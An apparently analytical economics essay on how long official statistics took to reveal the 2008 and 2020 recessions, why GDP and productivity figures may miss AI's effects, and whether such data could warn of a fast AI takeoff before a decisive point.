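| October 30 | Congress had passed a $700 billion bank rescue on October 3 | Third quarter: −0.3% | −2.1% |
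| December 23 | The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero | Third quarter: −0.5% | −2.1% |
| January 30, 2009 | The House had passed a large stimulus bill | Fourth quarter: −3.8% | −8.5% |
| February 27 | President Obama had signed the stimulus ten days earlier | Fourth quarter: −6.2% | −8.5% |
| March 26 | Share prices had hit their low on March 9 | Fourth quarter: −6.3% | −8.5% |

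*Gross Domestic Product, First Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2008) put growth at 0.6%, the same as in the quarter before. The later revision to −1.7% was about twice the average size, but it turned slow growth into a fall. The bureau's estimate for the last quarter of 2007 has varied even more, from 0.6% in April 2008 to slightly below zero by December and 2.5% now.

The second quarter was confusing for a different reason, which is that output grew during a recession, at a time when households were receiving tax rebates. On August 28, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits, Second Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2008) raised the estimate of growth from 1.9% to 3.3%. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement by Secretary Gutierrez on Revised Second Quarter GDP* (2008), Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez said that the growth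 "shows the resilience of our economy". Lehman Brothers went bankrupt 18 days later. The estimate was a little high, but perfect data would still have shown growth of 2.4%.

The NBER committee relied mainly on jobs because GDP did not clearly show the date of a peak. Payroll employment had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since. BEA also measures output by adding up incomes. This total should equal GDP, which adds up spending, because whatever a buyer spends is someone's income, but BEA calculates the two from partly separate data. The income measure had peaked in the third quarter of 2007, which fits the eventual recession date much better than the spending measure did.

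Payroll figures also showed the decline early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially reported a loss of 17,000 jobs for January 2008, and its first estimate for every later month of that year was also a loss. On September 5, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2008) put total losses for the first eight months at 605,000, an average of 76,000 a month. That was only about 0.05% of all jobs per month, so anyone following the figures could see that the labor market was weak, but could easily have expected a mild recession.

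In *NBER Eggheads Finally Proclaim Recession*, Frankel, a member of the NBER committee that declared the recession, responds to the complaint that everyone in the real world had known about it for some time. The complaint is fair if one wants a warning, but the committee's job is to keep a historical record, so it can wait for evidence that the decline is large and widespread.

### The fourth quarter of 2008

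The biggest failure of the early GDP figures came after Lehman's bankruptcy, when everybody knew the economy was in trouble. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter of 2008 (Advance)* (2009) reported that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8%. Four weeks later, its *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) revised this to 6.2%. Revisions at that stage averaged about half a percentage point, according to the bureau's *Real GDP Declines 6.2 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009), so this one was almost five times the usual size.

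Nearly half of the revision came from inventories, the goods that companies have made or bought but not yet sold. GDP counts production, so when sales fall and unsold goods pile up, GDP falls by less than sales do. Romer (2009), who chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out on January 30 that sales of US output had fallen at a rate of 5.1%, so the estimated change in inventories had offset about 1.3 points of the decline. BEA didn't yet have complete inventory data and had filled the gap with assumptions. The fuller data showed companies running their stocks down, and the offset shrank to 0.16 points. Exports had also been weaker than BEA had assumed.

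In March 2009 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revised its estimate of GDP growth in the fourth quarter of 2008 to an annual rate of −6.3%. The estimate didn't fall below −8% until the annual revision of July 2011, more than two and a half years after the quarter ended. Without annualizing, BEA's first estimate for the quarter implied that output fell about 1.0% in three months, while the current estimate implies about 2.2%. In February 2009, BEA estimated that output had fallen 0.8% from the last quarter of 2007 to the last quarter of 2008. The current figures imply a fall of about 2.5%.

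BLS also underestimated how fast employers were cutting jobs.

| Month in 2008 | First estimate published | First estimate | Third estimate, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | October 3 | −159,000 | −403,000 |
| October | November 7 | −240,000 | −423,000 |
| November | December 5 | −533,000 | −597,000 |
| December | January 9, 2009 | −524,000 | −681,000 |

The first estimates for these four months add up to about 1.5 million lost jobs, and the third estimates to 2.1 million. September's figure changed the most. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2008) raised that month's loss to 284,000, and in December the Bureau raised it again to 403,000. The survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and Lehman failed on September 15. So employers had probably begun to cut jobs much faster before Lehman failed, but the official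 figures did not show this until December.

After these revisions, the yearly check against tax records added another 902,000 lost jobs (CNNMoney, 2010). Lakshman Achuthan, who ran a business cycle research group, told CNNMoney that revisions tend to be larger around turning points. In January 2009, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2009) estimated that 2.6 million jobs were lost in 2008. The current series shows about 3.5 million.

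ADP, a private company that runs payrolls for other businesses, publishes its own employment estimate a couple of days before the official one. Haver Analytics' *ADP Report* (2009) records that ADP put private job losses in December 2008 at 693,000. This was much closer to BLS's third estimate of 681,000 for all jobs than BLS's first estimate of 524,000 had been. But one good month is little evidence of reliability. ADP's first estimate for November had been far too low, and even after revision it was 476,000, compared with BLS's 540,000.

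### What policymakers believed in 2008

The GDP figures of spring and summer 2008 made the outlook seem better than it was. In April, most Federal Reserve policymakers expected growth of between 0.3% and 1.2% over the year. In June they raised this to between 1.0% and 1.6%. On September 16, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, they left their main interest rate unchanged at 2%. Inflation above 5% gave them another reason to hold, but a published fall in output would have made that choice harder to defend.

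The stimulus of February 2009 may have been too small partly because of the early data. In early January, before BEA had published any estimate of fourth-quarter growth, Romer and the economist Jared Bernstein forecast that unemployment would peak at about 8% if Congress passed the stimulus. It reached 10% in October. When Obama signed the $787 billion law, the official growth estimate was still −3.8%. It is much less clear that Congress would have passed a larger stimulus if it had known the correct figure.

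Financial markets moved earlier than any of these statistics. In August 2007, banks became afraid to lend to each other, and the gap between the interest rate on their three-month loans and the expected overnight rate jumped from about 0.1 percentage points to more than 0.5. The Federal Reserve began to cut interest rates in September 2007, three months before the recession started. But share prices gave the opposite signal, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, rose to a record high on October 9. Shares have also given false alarms, as in October 1987, when they lost a fifth of their value in one day and no recession followed.

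Congress made some of the most important decisions of 2008 before GDP estimates showed any decline. It passed a first stimulus in February. The Department of Commerce's *Statement by Secretary Gutierrez on First Quarter GDP* (2008) mentioned the stimulus and reported growth of 0.6%. When Congress approved the bank rescue on October 3, its members could see banks failing, but the latest estimate, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product and Corporate Profits, Second Quarter 2008 (final)* (2008), was growth of 2.8%. The bureau's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2008 (advance)* (2008), published almost four weeks after the vote, showed a decline of only 0.3%.

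### March to July 2020

COVID-19 hit the economy much faster than the 2008 crisis did. In the table below, the later payroll figures are BLS's third estimates, and the later GDP figures are from December 2025.

| Date in 2020 | What had happened | Official figure published that day | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Congress had approved emergency health spending | February payrolls: +273,000 | +251,000 |
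| March 19 | San Francisco and its neighbors had told residents to stay at home, and California did so that day | Benefit claims, week to March 14: 281,000 | Little changed |
| March 26 | The Senate had passed a relief bill the night before | Benefit claims, week to March 21: 3.28 million | Little changed |
| March 26 | (same day) | GDP, last quarter of 2019: +2.1% | +2.8% |
| April 3 | Most states had told residents to stay at home | March payrolls: −701,000 | −1.37 million |
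| April 29 | Output was near its lowest point | GDP, first quarter: −4.8% | −5.2% |
| May 8 | Many states had begun to reopen | April payrolls: −20.5 million | −20.8 million |
| June 5 | Employers were rehiring | May payrolls: +2.5 million | +2.7 million |
| July 30 | The economy had been recovering for about three months | GDP, second quarter: −32.9% | −28.0% |

The first official statistic to show the COVID-19 collapse was new applications for unemployment benefits. States count these claims every week, and the federal government publishes the total the following Thursday. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Jobless Claims Jump to 3.28 Million, Quadruple Prior Record* (2020) reports that claims reached 3.28 million, up from 211,000 two weeks before, which was close to the lowest level in half a century. Nearly every state that sent in comments cited the virus as the cause, according to the Department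 of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), and hotels and restaurants were prominent among the industries they listed.

From 1990 to 2019, quarterly GDP growth averaged 2.6% with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The first estimate for the first quarter of 2008 was less than one standard deviation below that average, which is common. The first estimate for the second quarter of 2020 was 15 standard deviations below it, so a single quarter was enough to distinguish the COVID-19 contraction from noise. The only remaining delay was the time needed to collect and publish the figures, which was five days for unemployment claims.

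The claims data were inexact, though accurate enough to show that the economy had collapsed. On April 9, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) reported 6.6 million new claims and raised the previous week's total by 219,000, which was more than a whole week's claims in early March. Seasonal adjustment added to the error because it multiplied the raw count. At a time of year when claims usually run low, a 10% upward adjustment adds 20,000 to a count of 200,000 but 600,000 to a count of six million, even though the layoffs caused by the virus weren't seasonal. Later that year, the government switched to a method that adds or subtracts a fixed number. Some people also filed more than once, and overloaded state offices took weeks to process other claims.

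The March jobs report, published on April 3, 2020, showed a loss of 701,000 jobs. By then, about ten million people had applied for unemployment benefits in two weeks. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020) explains that both employment surveys asked about the period around March 12, so they missed the second half of the month. If the lockdowns had begun ten days earlier, the April 3 report would have reflected them.

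### Misclassified workers and the recession call

The April 2020 jobs report, published on May 8, put unemployment at 14.7%, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. The true rate was probably close to 20%. The household survey is supposed to count people on temporary layoff as unemployed. However, many people whose workplaces had closed told interviewers that they had a job but weren't at work, and the interviewers recorded them as employed but absent for "other reasons", a category that includes people on jury duty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics noticed that this group was far too large and said in the report that the unemployment rate would have been almost five percentage points higher if the extra people had been counted as unemployed on temporary layoff. It left the official figure alone because its policy is not to change answers after the interviews.

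The payroll survey was slow to register the job losses in March, but its estimate for April barely changed afterwards, moving from a loss of 20.5 million jobs to 20.8 million. However, the survey counts anyone who received pay as employed, including people whose employers were paying them to stay at home, so the NBER committee gave it less weight than usual.

The committee announced on June 8, 2020, that activity had peaked in February. This took less than four months, compared with almost a year in 2008, because the fall was so large and widespread that the committee was willing to call it a recession even if it turned out to be short. The committee later decided that the recession had ended in April, so it had announced the start more than a month after the end.

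GDP showed the collapse even later. The first-quarter figure combined two fairly normal months with the collapse in late March. IndustryWeek's *Coronavirus Recession Began in February Trade Group Says* (2020) reports that the latest figure available when the committee met was BEA's second estimate, a fall of 5%. The second-quarter estimate, published on July 30, was −32.9% at an annual rate, which meant that output was about 9.5% lower than in the first quarter. By then the third quarter was a third over, and BEA now estimates that GDP grew at an annual rate of 34.9% in that quarter, so someone who relied on GDP alone would have first seen the worst of the crash during the rebound.

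### Faster data built that spring

Economists built new measures within weeks rather than wait until July. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a Weekly Economic Index, which combines ten series, such as retail sales, tax withholding, railroad traffic and electricity use, into one estimate of growth over the past year. Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, collected records from card processors and payroll companies and published daily or weekly figures on spending and employment, in many places down to the county. The Census Bureau, which normally takes months or years to design a survey, began its Household Pulse Survey on April 23 and published the first results within a month.

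The Weekly Economic Index was right about when the COVID-19 recession hit bottom and roughly right about its depth, three months before the GDP release. It reached its low point in late April, the month in which the NBER committee later placed the end of the recession, and implied that output was more than 10% lower than a year earlier. BEA's current figures show second-quarter output about 7% lower than a year earlier, but the worst week should look worse than the quarter's average.

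ADP's estimate did much worse than it had in January 2009. On June 3, 2020, ADP reported that private employers had cut 2.76 million jobs in May. Two days later, BLS reported a gain of 2.5 million, which surprised nearly every forecaster, and ADP eventually revised its figure to a gain of about three million. Job losses had been enormous in April, and ADP's method missed the return to growth in May. When employment changes quickly, early estimates that rely on recent months can get even the direction wrong.

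Speed also made the Census Bureau's results somewhat less accurate. Fewer than one in twenty of the households it contacted for the first Pulse survey replied. People who answer such surveys differ from people who don't, and the resulting bias does not shrink as the number of respondents grows. In spring 2021, the survey had about 75,000 respondents but overestimated the share of adults who had had a COVID-19 vaccine by 14 percentage points, compared with medical records.

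A measure with such errors can still be very useful when spending falls by a third in two weeks. It would be much less useful for detecting whether AI has added one percentage point to growth, because a small change in the mix of a payroll company's clients or a survey's respondents could move the measure just as much.

### Acting on the cause

Most of the big decisions in March 2020 came before any economic statistic showed the damage. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates on March 3 and again, almost to zero, on March 15. Governors closed schools and restaurants because hospitals in Italy were running out of beds and cases in New York were rising quickly. On March 16, epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans could die if nobody did anything to slow the epidemic. At that time the latest jobs report showed 273,000 new jobs and unemployment of 3.5%.

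The Senate also passed the relief law before the March 26 unemployment claims were published, voting 96 to 0 late on March 25. The law provided about $2.2 trillion for payments to households, larger unemployment benefits and support for businesses. The claims may have helped speed the bill through the House, but they can't explain the Senate vote. Senators could already foresee that waiters would lose their jobs when restaurants closed. The President signed the law on March 27, 125 days before the GDP release that showed the damage.

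Health data were also delayed, because people took several days to develop symptoms and then waited for scarce tests. If infections double every three days and take two weeks to appear in the case count, the true number of new infections is about 25 times the reported number. Officials could correct for this because they had seen the same virus spread in China and Italy and had a reasonable theory of how it would continue. Even with the delay, this direct evidence of the cause arrived about four months before the GDP data.

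Seeing the cause of a crisis is not enough if people disagree about its effects. Publicly available data showed American mortgage defaults rising well before the 2008 recession. Yet in March 2007, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. Policymakers didn't know how heavily banks had bet on those mortgages or how the losses would spread. AI currently looks more like the 2008 crisis than COVID-19. Developers and governments can observe many of its capabilities, but they disagree deeply about what those capabilities will lead to, as the argument over slow adoption shows.

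### What carries over to AI

Both shocks were falls in output, and output can fall much faster than it can rise. A restaurant can close in an afternoon but takes months to open. Even very capable AI would need computers, customers and changes in how companies work before it could raise output by 8%, as much as output fell in the spring of 2020. The growth effects of AI are therefore more likely to begin with small changes, like those of early 2008, than with a single very large one. The loss of 17,000 jobs in January 2008 looked much like the start of a mild slowdown, and the loss of 6,000 in November 2026 is just as hard to interpret.

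Mass layoffs are the main exception. If many employers replaced workers with AI within a few weeks, benefit claims would probably show it within days, as they did in 2020. But claims miss companies that only stop hiring, since people who never had a job usually can't claim benefits. The cause of the layoffs would also be harder to identify than in March 2020, when states could name the virus. A company that lays off programmers might be responding to AI, high interest rates or a fall in its own share price, and may not know how much each contributed.

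The diffusion lag makes an even bigger difference. In 2020 it was close to zero, because people lost their jobs within days of the closures, and unemployment claims showed this ten days after the first lockdown order. In 2008, mortgage losses took months to reach employers. With AI the lag might last years, and even a daily GDP figure would give no warning of a decisive event during that time.

In 2008, BEA and BLS filled gaps in their data with patterns from more normal times, so their first estimates understated the collapse. If AI suddenly raised growth, the same kind of assumption would probably lead them to understate the boom.

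Late action was also still worth taking in both recessions, because unemployment can fall again and a government that has spent too little can spend more. Obama signed his stimulus 14 months after the 2008 recession began, and it could still support people who were out of work. Congress sent out further payments long after the spring of 2020. A decision-maker who misses a point of no return for AI can't correct the mistake later, so a delay that did repairable harm in 2008 could make a warning worthless.

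## What economic statistics would miss even without delay

Even if BEA could publish exact GDP figures every evening, they might show little unusual change while AI advanced quickly, because AI can do a great deal of work without greatly changing how much buyers spend on final goods and services.

### How AI can advance without moving GDP

The gap matters most for work that an AI company does for itself. BEA has no sale price for software or research that a company makes for its own use, so it values them largely by what they cost to produce. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a telephone company that spends $50 on research and $50 on programming to build its own AI customer service, which adds $100 to GDP. If an AI company spent $1 billion a year on research and its newest model tripled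 what the same staff and computers could discover, which is how AI research automation would begin, BEA would still record about $1 billion. The recorded figure would rise only if the company also hired more people or bought more computing.

AI is also hard to see when one business sells it to another. The AI is then an intermediate input, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and GDP doesn't count it separately. In another of Highfill and colleagues' examples, a software firm pays $25 for an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. GDP rises by $100, with $25 credited to the AI provider and $75 to the software firm. If the firm had paid its own programmers $25 more instead, GDP would also have risen by $100. Any productivity gain from the AI ends up in the software firm's profit, where nobody can separate it from the effects of good management. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga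 (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a household's ChatGPT subscription counts towards GDP directly, while a company's subscription for its employees is an intermediate input.

Real GDP also depends on price indexes, which can miss improvements in quality. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month two years in a row but does twice as much useful work in the second. A perfect index would show its price halving, so the measured output from each subscription would double, but an index based on the advertised price would show no change. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If accountants use AI to halve their fees and prepare the same number of tax returns, their output can appear to fall.

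A service that becomes nearly free has little weight in GDP, even if the price index is perfect, because BEA weights each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a country's households spend $10 billion a year on tutoring and $90 billion on everything else. AI gradually cuts the price of tutoring by 99%, and households buy ten times as much of it, so spending on tutoring falls to $1 billion. If nothing else changes, real GDP rises by about 10% in total. If the price then falls by another 99% and households again buy ten times as much, real GDP rises by only another 1%.

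Slow tasks can also hold back total output. Suppose a builder needs 10 hours of design and 90 hours of construction for each house, and has enough staff for 1,000 hours a week, or ten houses. Then AI takes over the design work. If the designers can lay bricks, the company builds about 11 houses a week. If they can't, it still builds ten, and the designers lose their jobs. In that case flat GDP would be accurate, and employment figures would be a better place to look for AI's effect. Output would jump only once machines could do the construction too. The same thing can happen in AI research and in software companies, where faster coding adds little to total output if testing or approval takes most of the time.

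So far, the amount missing from GDP seems small. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to US output since 2022, of which official GDP had counted $45 billion. The difference is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, far too small to distinguish from noise.

### Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP"

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey tried to measure AI production directly instead of looking for it in GDP. They start with projections of how much electricity US data centers use for AI, then use data on how much power each type of chip draws and how common it is to estimate how many hours the chips run. They multiply those hours by each chip's rental price to get the cost of the computing, which was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Spending therefore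 grew by more than 140% a year. The amount of computing grew faster, by more than 210% a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. They checked this against a separate estimate from worldwide chip sales, which showed spending growing even faster.

The next step is to adjust for quality. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to training and research and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. For inference, they tracked the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell by 97% a year. But the models' answers were also getting about 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by 94%, or about 16-fold. Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold, which gives

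**2.45 × 16 ≈ 39 times as much inference output each year**

The training figure is based on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. Combined with the growth in computing power, this means training output grows almost ninefold a year. Averaging the two halves gives growth of about 2,300% a year, or 24-fold. In other fast-moving industries such as semiconductors, a quality-adjusted price fall of 20% to 30% a year counts as an outlier.

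They then imagine that all data centers and AI research labs are on an island that trades with the human economy. The island buys electricity and labor and sells AI services, and the models it trains count as investment:

**AI GDP = training and research computing + AI services − electricity and labor**

For 2025 this is 110 + 164 − 23, or about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025.

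This growth rate is a poor guide to economic value. At 2023 prices, the AI GDP of 2025 would be worth $31 trillion, slightly more than the entire US economy, but nobody would have paid that much for the AI output. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The economist Timothy Taylor similarly objects on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), that beyond some point extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users, so 2,000% more AI output need not be 2,000% more valuable.

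If all the quality gains had passed straight into final output, real GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey present this as an upper bound and don't claim that official growth figures are materially wrong today. Earlier studies found that GDP missed some of the value of the internet, but too little to explain the weak productivity growth of the time. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because the internet's benefits were limited by people's time and attention, whereas AI might replace the people.

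Korinek and McKelvey argue that separate accounts for AI would provide an early signal if its role in the economy grew quickly. This is partly convincing, because the accounts start from computing rather than revenue and so include free chatbots and research inside AI companies, both of which GDP handles badly. But their index has already grown by 2,600% a year twice while the economy looked fairly normal, so it is hard to know what rate should cause alarm. The index could also slow down just as ordinary GDP took off. Korinek and McKelvey expect that once AI can replace workers across the economy, its price will depend more on human wages and may stop falling so fast, which would reduce quality-adjusted growth in AI GDP.

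The index would also be weak at detecting a fast takeoff. Its inference prices come from models that anyone can buy, so a breakthrough that a company kept secret wouldn't affect them. Its electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 figures partly reflect a forecast. Anyone worried about the benchmark scores behind the quality adjustment can look at them directly. The dollar figure before quality adjustment is probably more useful. It was a little under 1% of US GDP in 2025, and if it kept growing by 145% a year while the rest of the economy didn't grow, it would reach about 5% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. That would be a useful warning of a slow takeoff.

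BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, describes a similar plan in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, note that BEA's detailed tables have no category for AI alone, though they distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. They expect that new government data collections to fix this would take many years, so the first estimates will probably have to rely on company reports and private data.

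### The productivity J-curve

The reorganization that slows the spread of a new technology can also distort productivity figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) treats this reorganization as investment, since companies pay for it now and benefit later. National accounts measure most of it poorly or not at all.

Consider a company whose 100 workers make $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. The company then produces $9 million of goods with the same hours, so measured labor productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are making something valuable. Two years later the new system is ready, all 100 workers return to production, and output reaches $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point. Total factor productivity now overstates the improvement because some of the extra output comes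 from the earlier reorganization, which the accounts never recorded as capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

The main evidence comes from computers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted US data for the hidden investments that went with hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The gap is large, but if it built up over 20 years, it lowered measured growth by only about 0.7 points a year. The estimate also depends on the size of unrecorded investments, which they inferred partly from how investors valued companies. The timing is also consistent with hidden investment, since businesses bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, long before productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s. American factories took even longer to benefit from electricity, though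 a long delay alone doesn't show that hidden investment caused it.

There are some signs of the same pattern with AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most companies that adopted AI early in industry had disruptions at first and improvements later. The national figures show neither a clear dip nor a clear rise from AI. Productivity has grown faster in industries highly exposed to AI, but Soto and colleagues found that the trends in more and less exposed industries had been fairly steady over time. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

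Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures could mean either that AI is not very useful or that companies are preparing to use it. Productivity could still be falling at the end of a takeoff that lasted only two years.

### Data center investment

Data centers show up in GDP much earlier than the benefits of AI. Building one counts as investment immediately, even if nobody uses the computers until the following year. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore say AI first appears in the accounts as spending. In the first three quarters of 2025, US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46%.

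Economists disagree about how much this added to GDP growth, mainly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. If a company buys $100 million of servers assembled in Mexico, investment rises by $100 million, but BEA subtracts $100 million of imports because the servers are Mexican output, so GDP doesn't change. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that equipment and software for processing information accounted for 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. The research firm Evercore ISI put AI investment's contribution at 70% without subtracting imports, while Carpinelli and colleagues got about 20% after subtracting them. When they instead added up the output of technology industries, including their services, they got about 40%.

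Soto and colleagues made estimates for individual quarters, which Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software, including imports | 92% of the growth in demand |
| Evercore ISI | First half of 2025 | AI investment, including imports | 70% |
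| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Technology investment minus imports | About 20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Output of technology industries | About 40% |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, data centers, power facilities and computers, minus computer imports | 0.14 percentage points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | 0.73 points out of 2.1 |

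The contribution can swing widely because of when equipment arrives. Before subtracting imports, Soto and colleagues' estimate rose by a little over half, from 0.75 points in the fourth quarter of 2025 to about 1.2 in the first quarter of 2026. After subtracting imports, it rose fivefold.

It is easy to overestimate how much the AI boom contributed to a strong quarter, such as the latest one. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This calculation leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which would add something.

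Part of the disagreement is about what to include. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes a breakdown by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that also counts research and development. Every such category contains spending unrelated to AI. The official data may miss some AI investment too. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment made US GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the earlier trend. It says this is probably too low, because existing methods may not capture all spending by the five biggest builders. Carpinelli and colleagues add that statisticians could mistake some servers for intermediate inputs.

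A surge in data center building is partly a response to existing demand. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. At those prices, a rack that is always rented pays for itself within a year. But some of the biggest customers are AI companies spending their investors' money, so the rent also partly reflects investors' hopes about the future.

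Data center investment is better evidence of what companies expect from AI than of what AI can already do. It still deserves attention, because companies order the chips they need to train and run more powerful systems before those systems exist. But investors can be wrong, as they were when telephone companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Investment could also fall because lenders became nervous, even if the technology was still improving. And a software intelligence explosion could happen on existing chips even if data center construction stopped.

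## Comparing the length of takeoff with the delay in the data

Statistics can warn of a decisive event only if, before takeoff ends, AI changes the economy and agencies publish clear evidence of the change. The table shows the time left after subtracting a diffusion lag and a detection delay from three estimates of how long takeoff lasts. All figures are in months, and the diffusion lags are assumptions.

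| Case | Length of takeoff | Diffusion lag (assumed) | Detection delay | Warning time | Warning time if detection takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-led takeoff | 48 | 12 | 10 | +26 | +35 |
| Middle case | 36 | 24 | 9 | +3 | +11 |
| Software intelligence explosion | 17 | 24 | 9 | −16 | −8 |

The 48 months are the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, the 36 months are Davidson's median, and the 17 months are Chan and colleagues' estimate of the time from full automation of AI research to a tenfold pace of progress. The nine-month detection delay covers two quarters of data, one month until the first GDP estimate, and two months of early revisions. The growth-led case gets an extra month because growth would build up more gradually.

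These detection delays are optimistic. Two quarters are enough to detect a sudden rise in growth of about five percentage points, but a one-point rise could take more than ten years to distinguish from noise. The growth-led case, however, understates the warning. Output is already growing very fast during a four-year doubling, so most of the diffusion has arguably happened before the measured period begins. Without the 12-month lag, the warning would be 38 months.

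The calculation also assumes that the decisive event comes at the end of each takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after AI can do all jobs. The middle case would have 15 months of warning instead of three if the decisive event came at the end of that year, and none if it came six months before AI could do all jobs.

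A faster statistic makes a big difference in the middle case, where it provides eight of the 11 months of warning. It would give no warning in the last case, where the lag is 24 months. The economy starts to change seven months after the decisive event, so even a statistic with no delay would be seven months late.

The 17 months are only a central estimate. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add uncertainty about the returns to research effort to the same growth equation. When an explosion happens, the median time until the model's software quality becomes infinite is 17.3 months, but 15% of explosions take more than five years. They chose the distribution for illustration, so it isn't a forecast. Under this distribution, about 27% of explosions last longer than the 33 months that diffusion and detection take together. Cutting the detection delay to one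 month would raise this share to 36%, and halving the diffusion lag instead would raise it to 42%.

### Weaker AI that is already spreading

The last case assumes that diffusion starts on the day AI takes over all AI research, but employers would have been using weaker systems for years by then. If diffusion starts 12 months earlier, the warning time is 17 + 12 − 24 − 9, or minus four months. If it starts 24 months earlier, the warning time is eight months.

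| Diffusion starts | Economy starts to change, counted from full automation | Warning time | Warning time if detection takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At full automation | Month 24 | −16 | −8 |
| 12 months earlier | Month 12 | −4 | +4 |
| 24 months earlier | Month 0 | +8 | +16 |

This is a serious objection to the finding that statistics would come too late, because a head start can make them come in time. But the earlier AI is weaker, so its effect on growth is smaller and takes longer to detect. If it added three percentage points to growth, forecasters would need about five quarters of data, plus a month for publication, which would cut the warning from eight months to one.

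Present-day figures suggest what the early signal might look like. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. If AI also took over the rest of AI research at that point, the systems with a 24-month head start would be those of mid-2026. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on a national survey, 40.5% of US workers used generative AI for work in August 2026, and it saved 2.1% of all working hours. Even if workers had turned all that time into extra output, AI would have added a little under 0.6 percentage points a year to growth since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It would take more than thirty years to distinguish a rise that small from noise.

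AI's contribution to growth depends on how fast the time it saves increases, and that time may not be increasing at the moment. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, puts the tracker's May figure at 2.2% of working hours. To add five percentage points to growth, AI would have to save roughly another 5% of all working hours within a year, more than twice the total saved so far.

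The savings are also workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Newer tools are much better, but the trial is a reason not to treat reported savings as output.

Executives don't expect AI to have large economic effects soon. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. For the next three, they predicted on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year, and cut employment by 0.7%.

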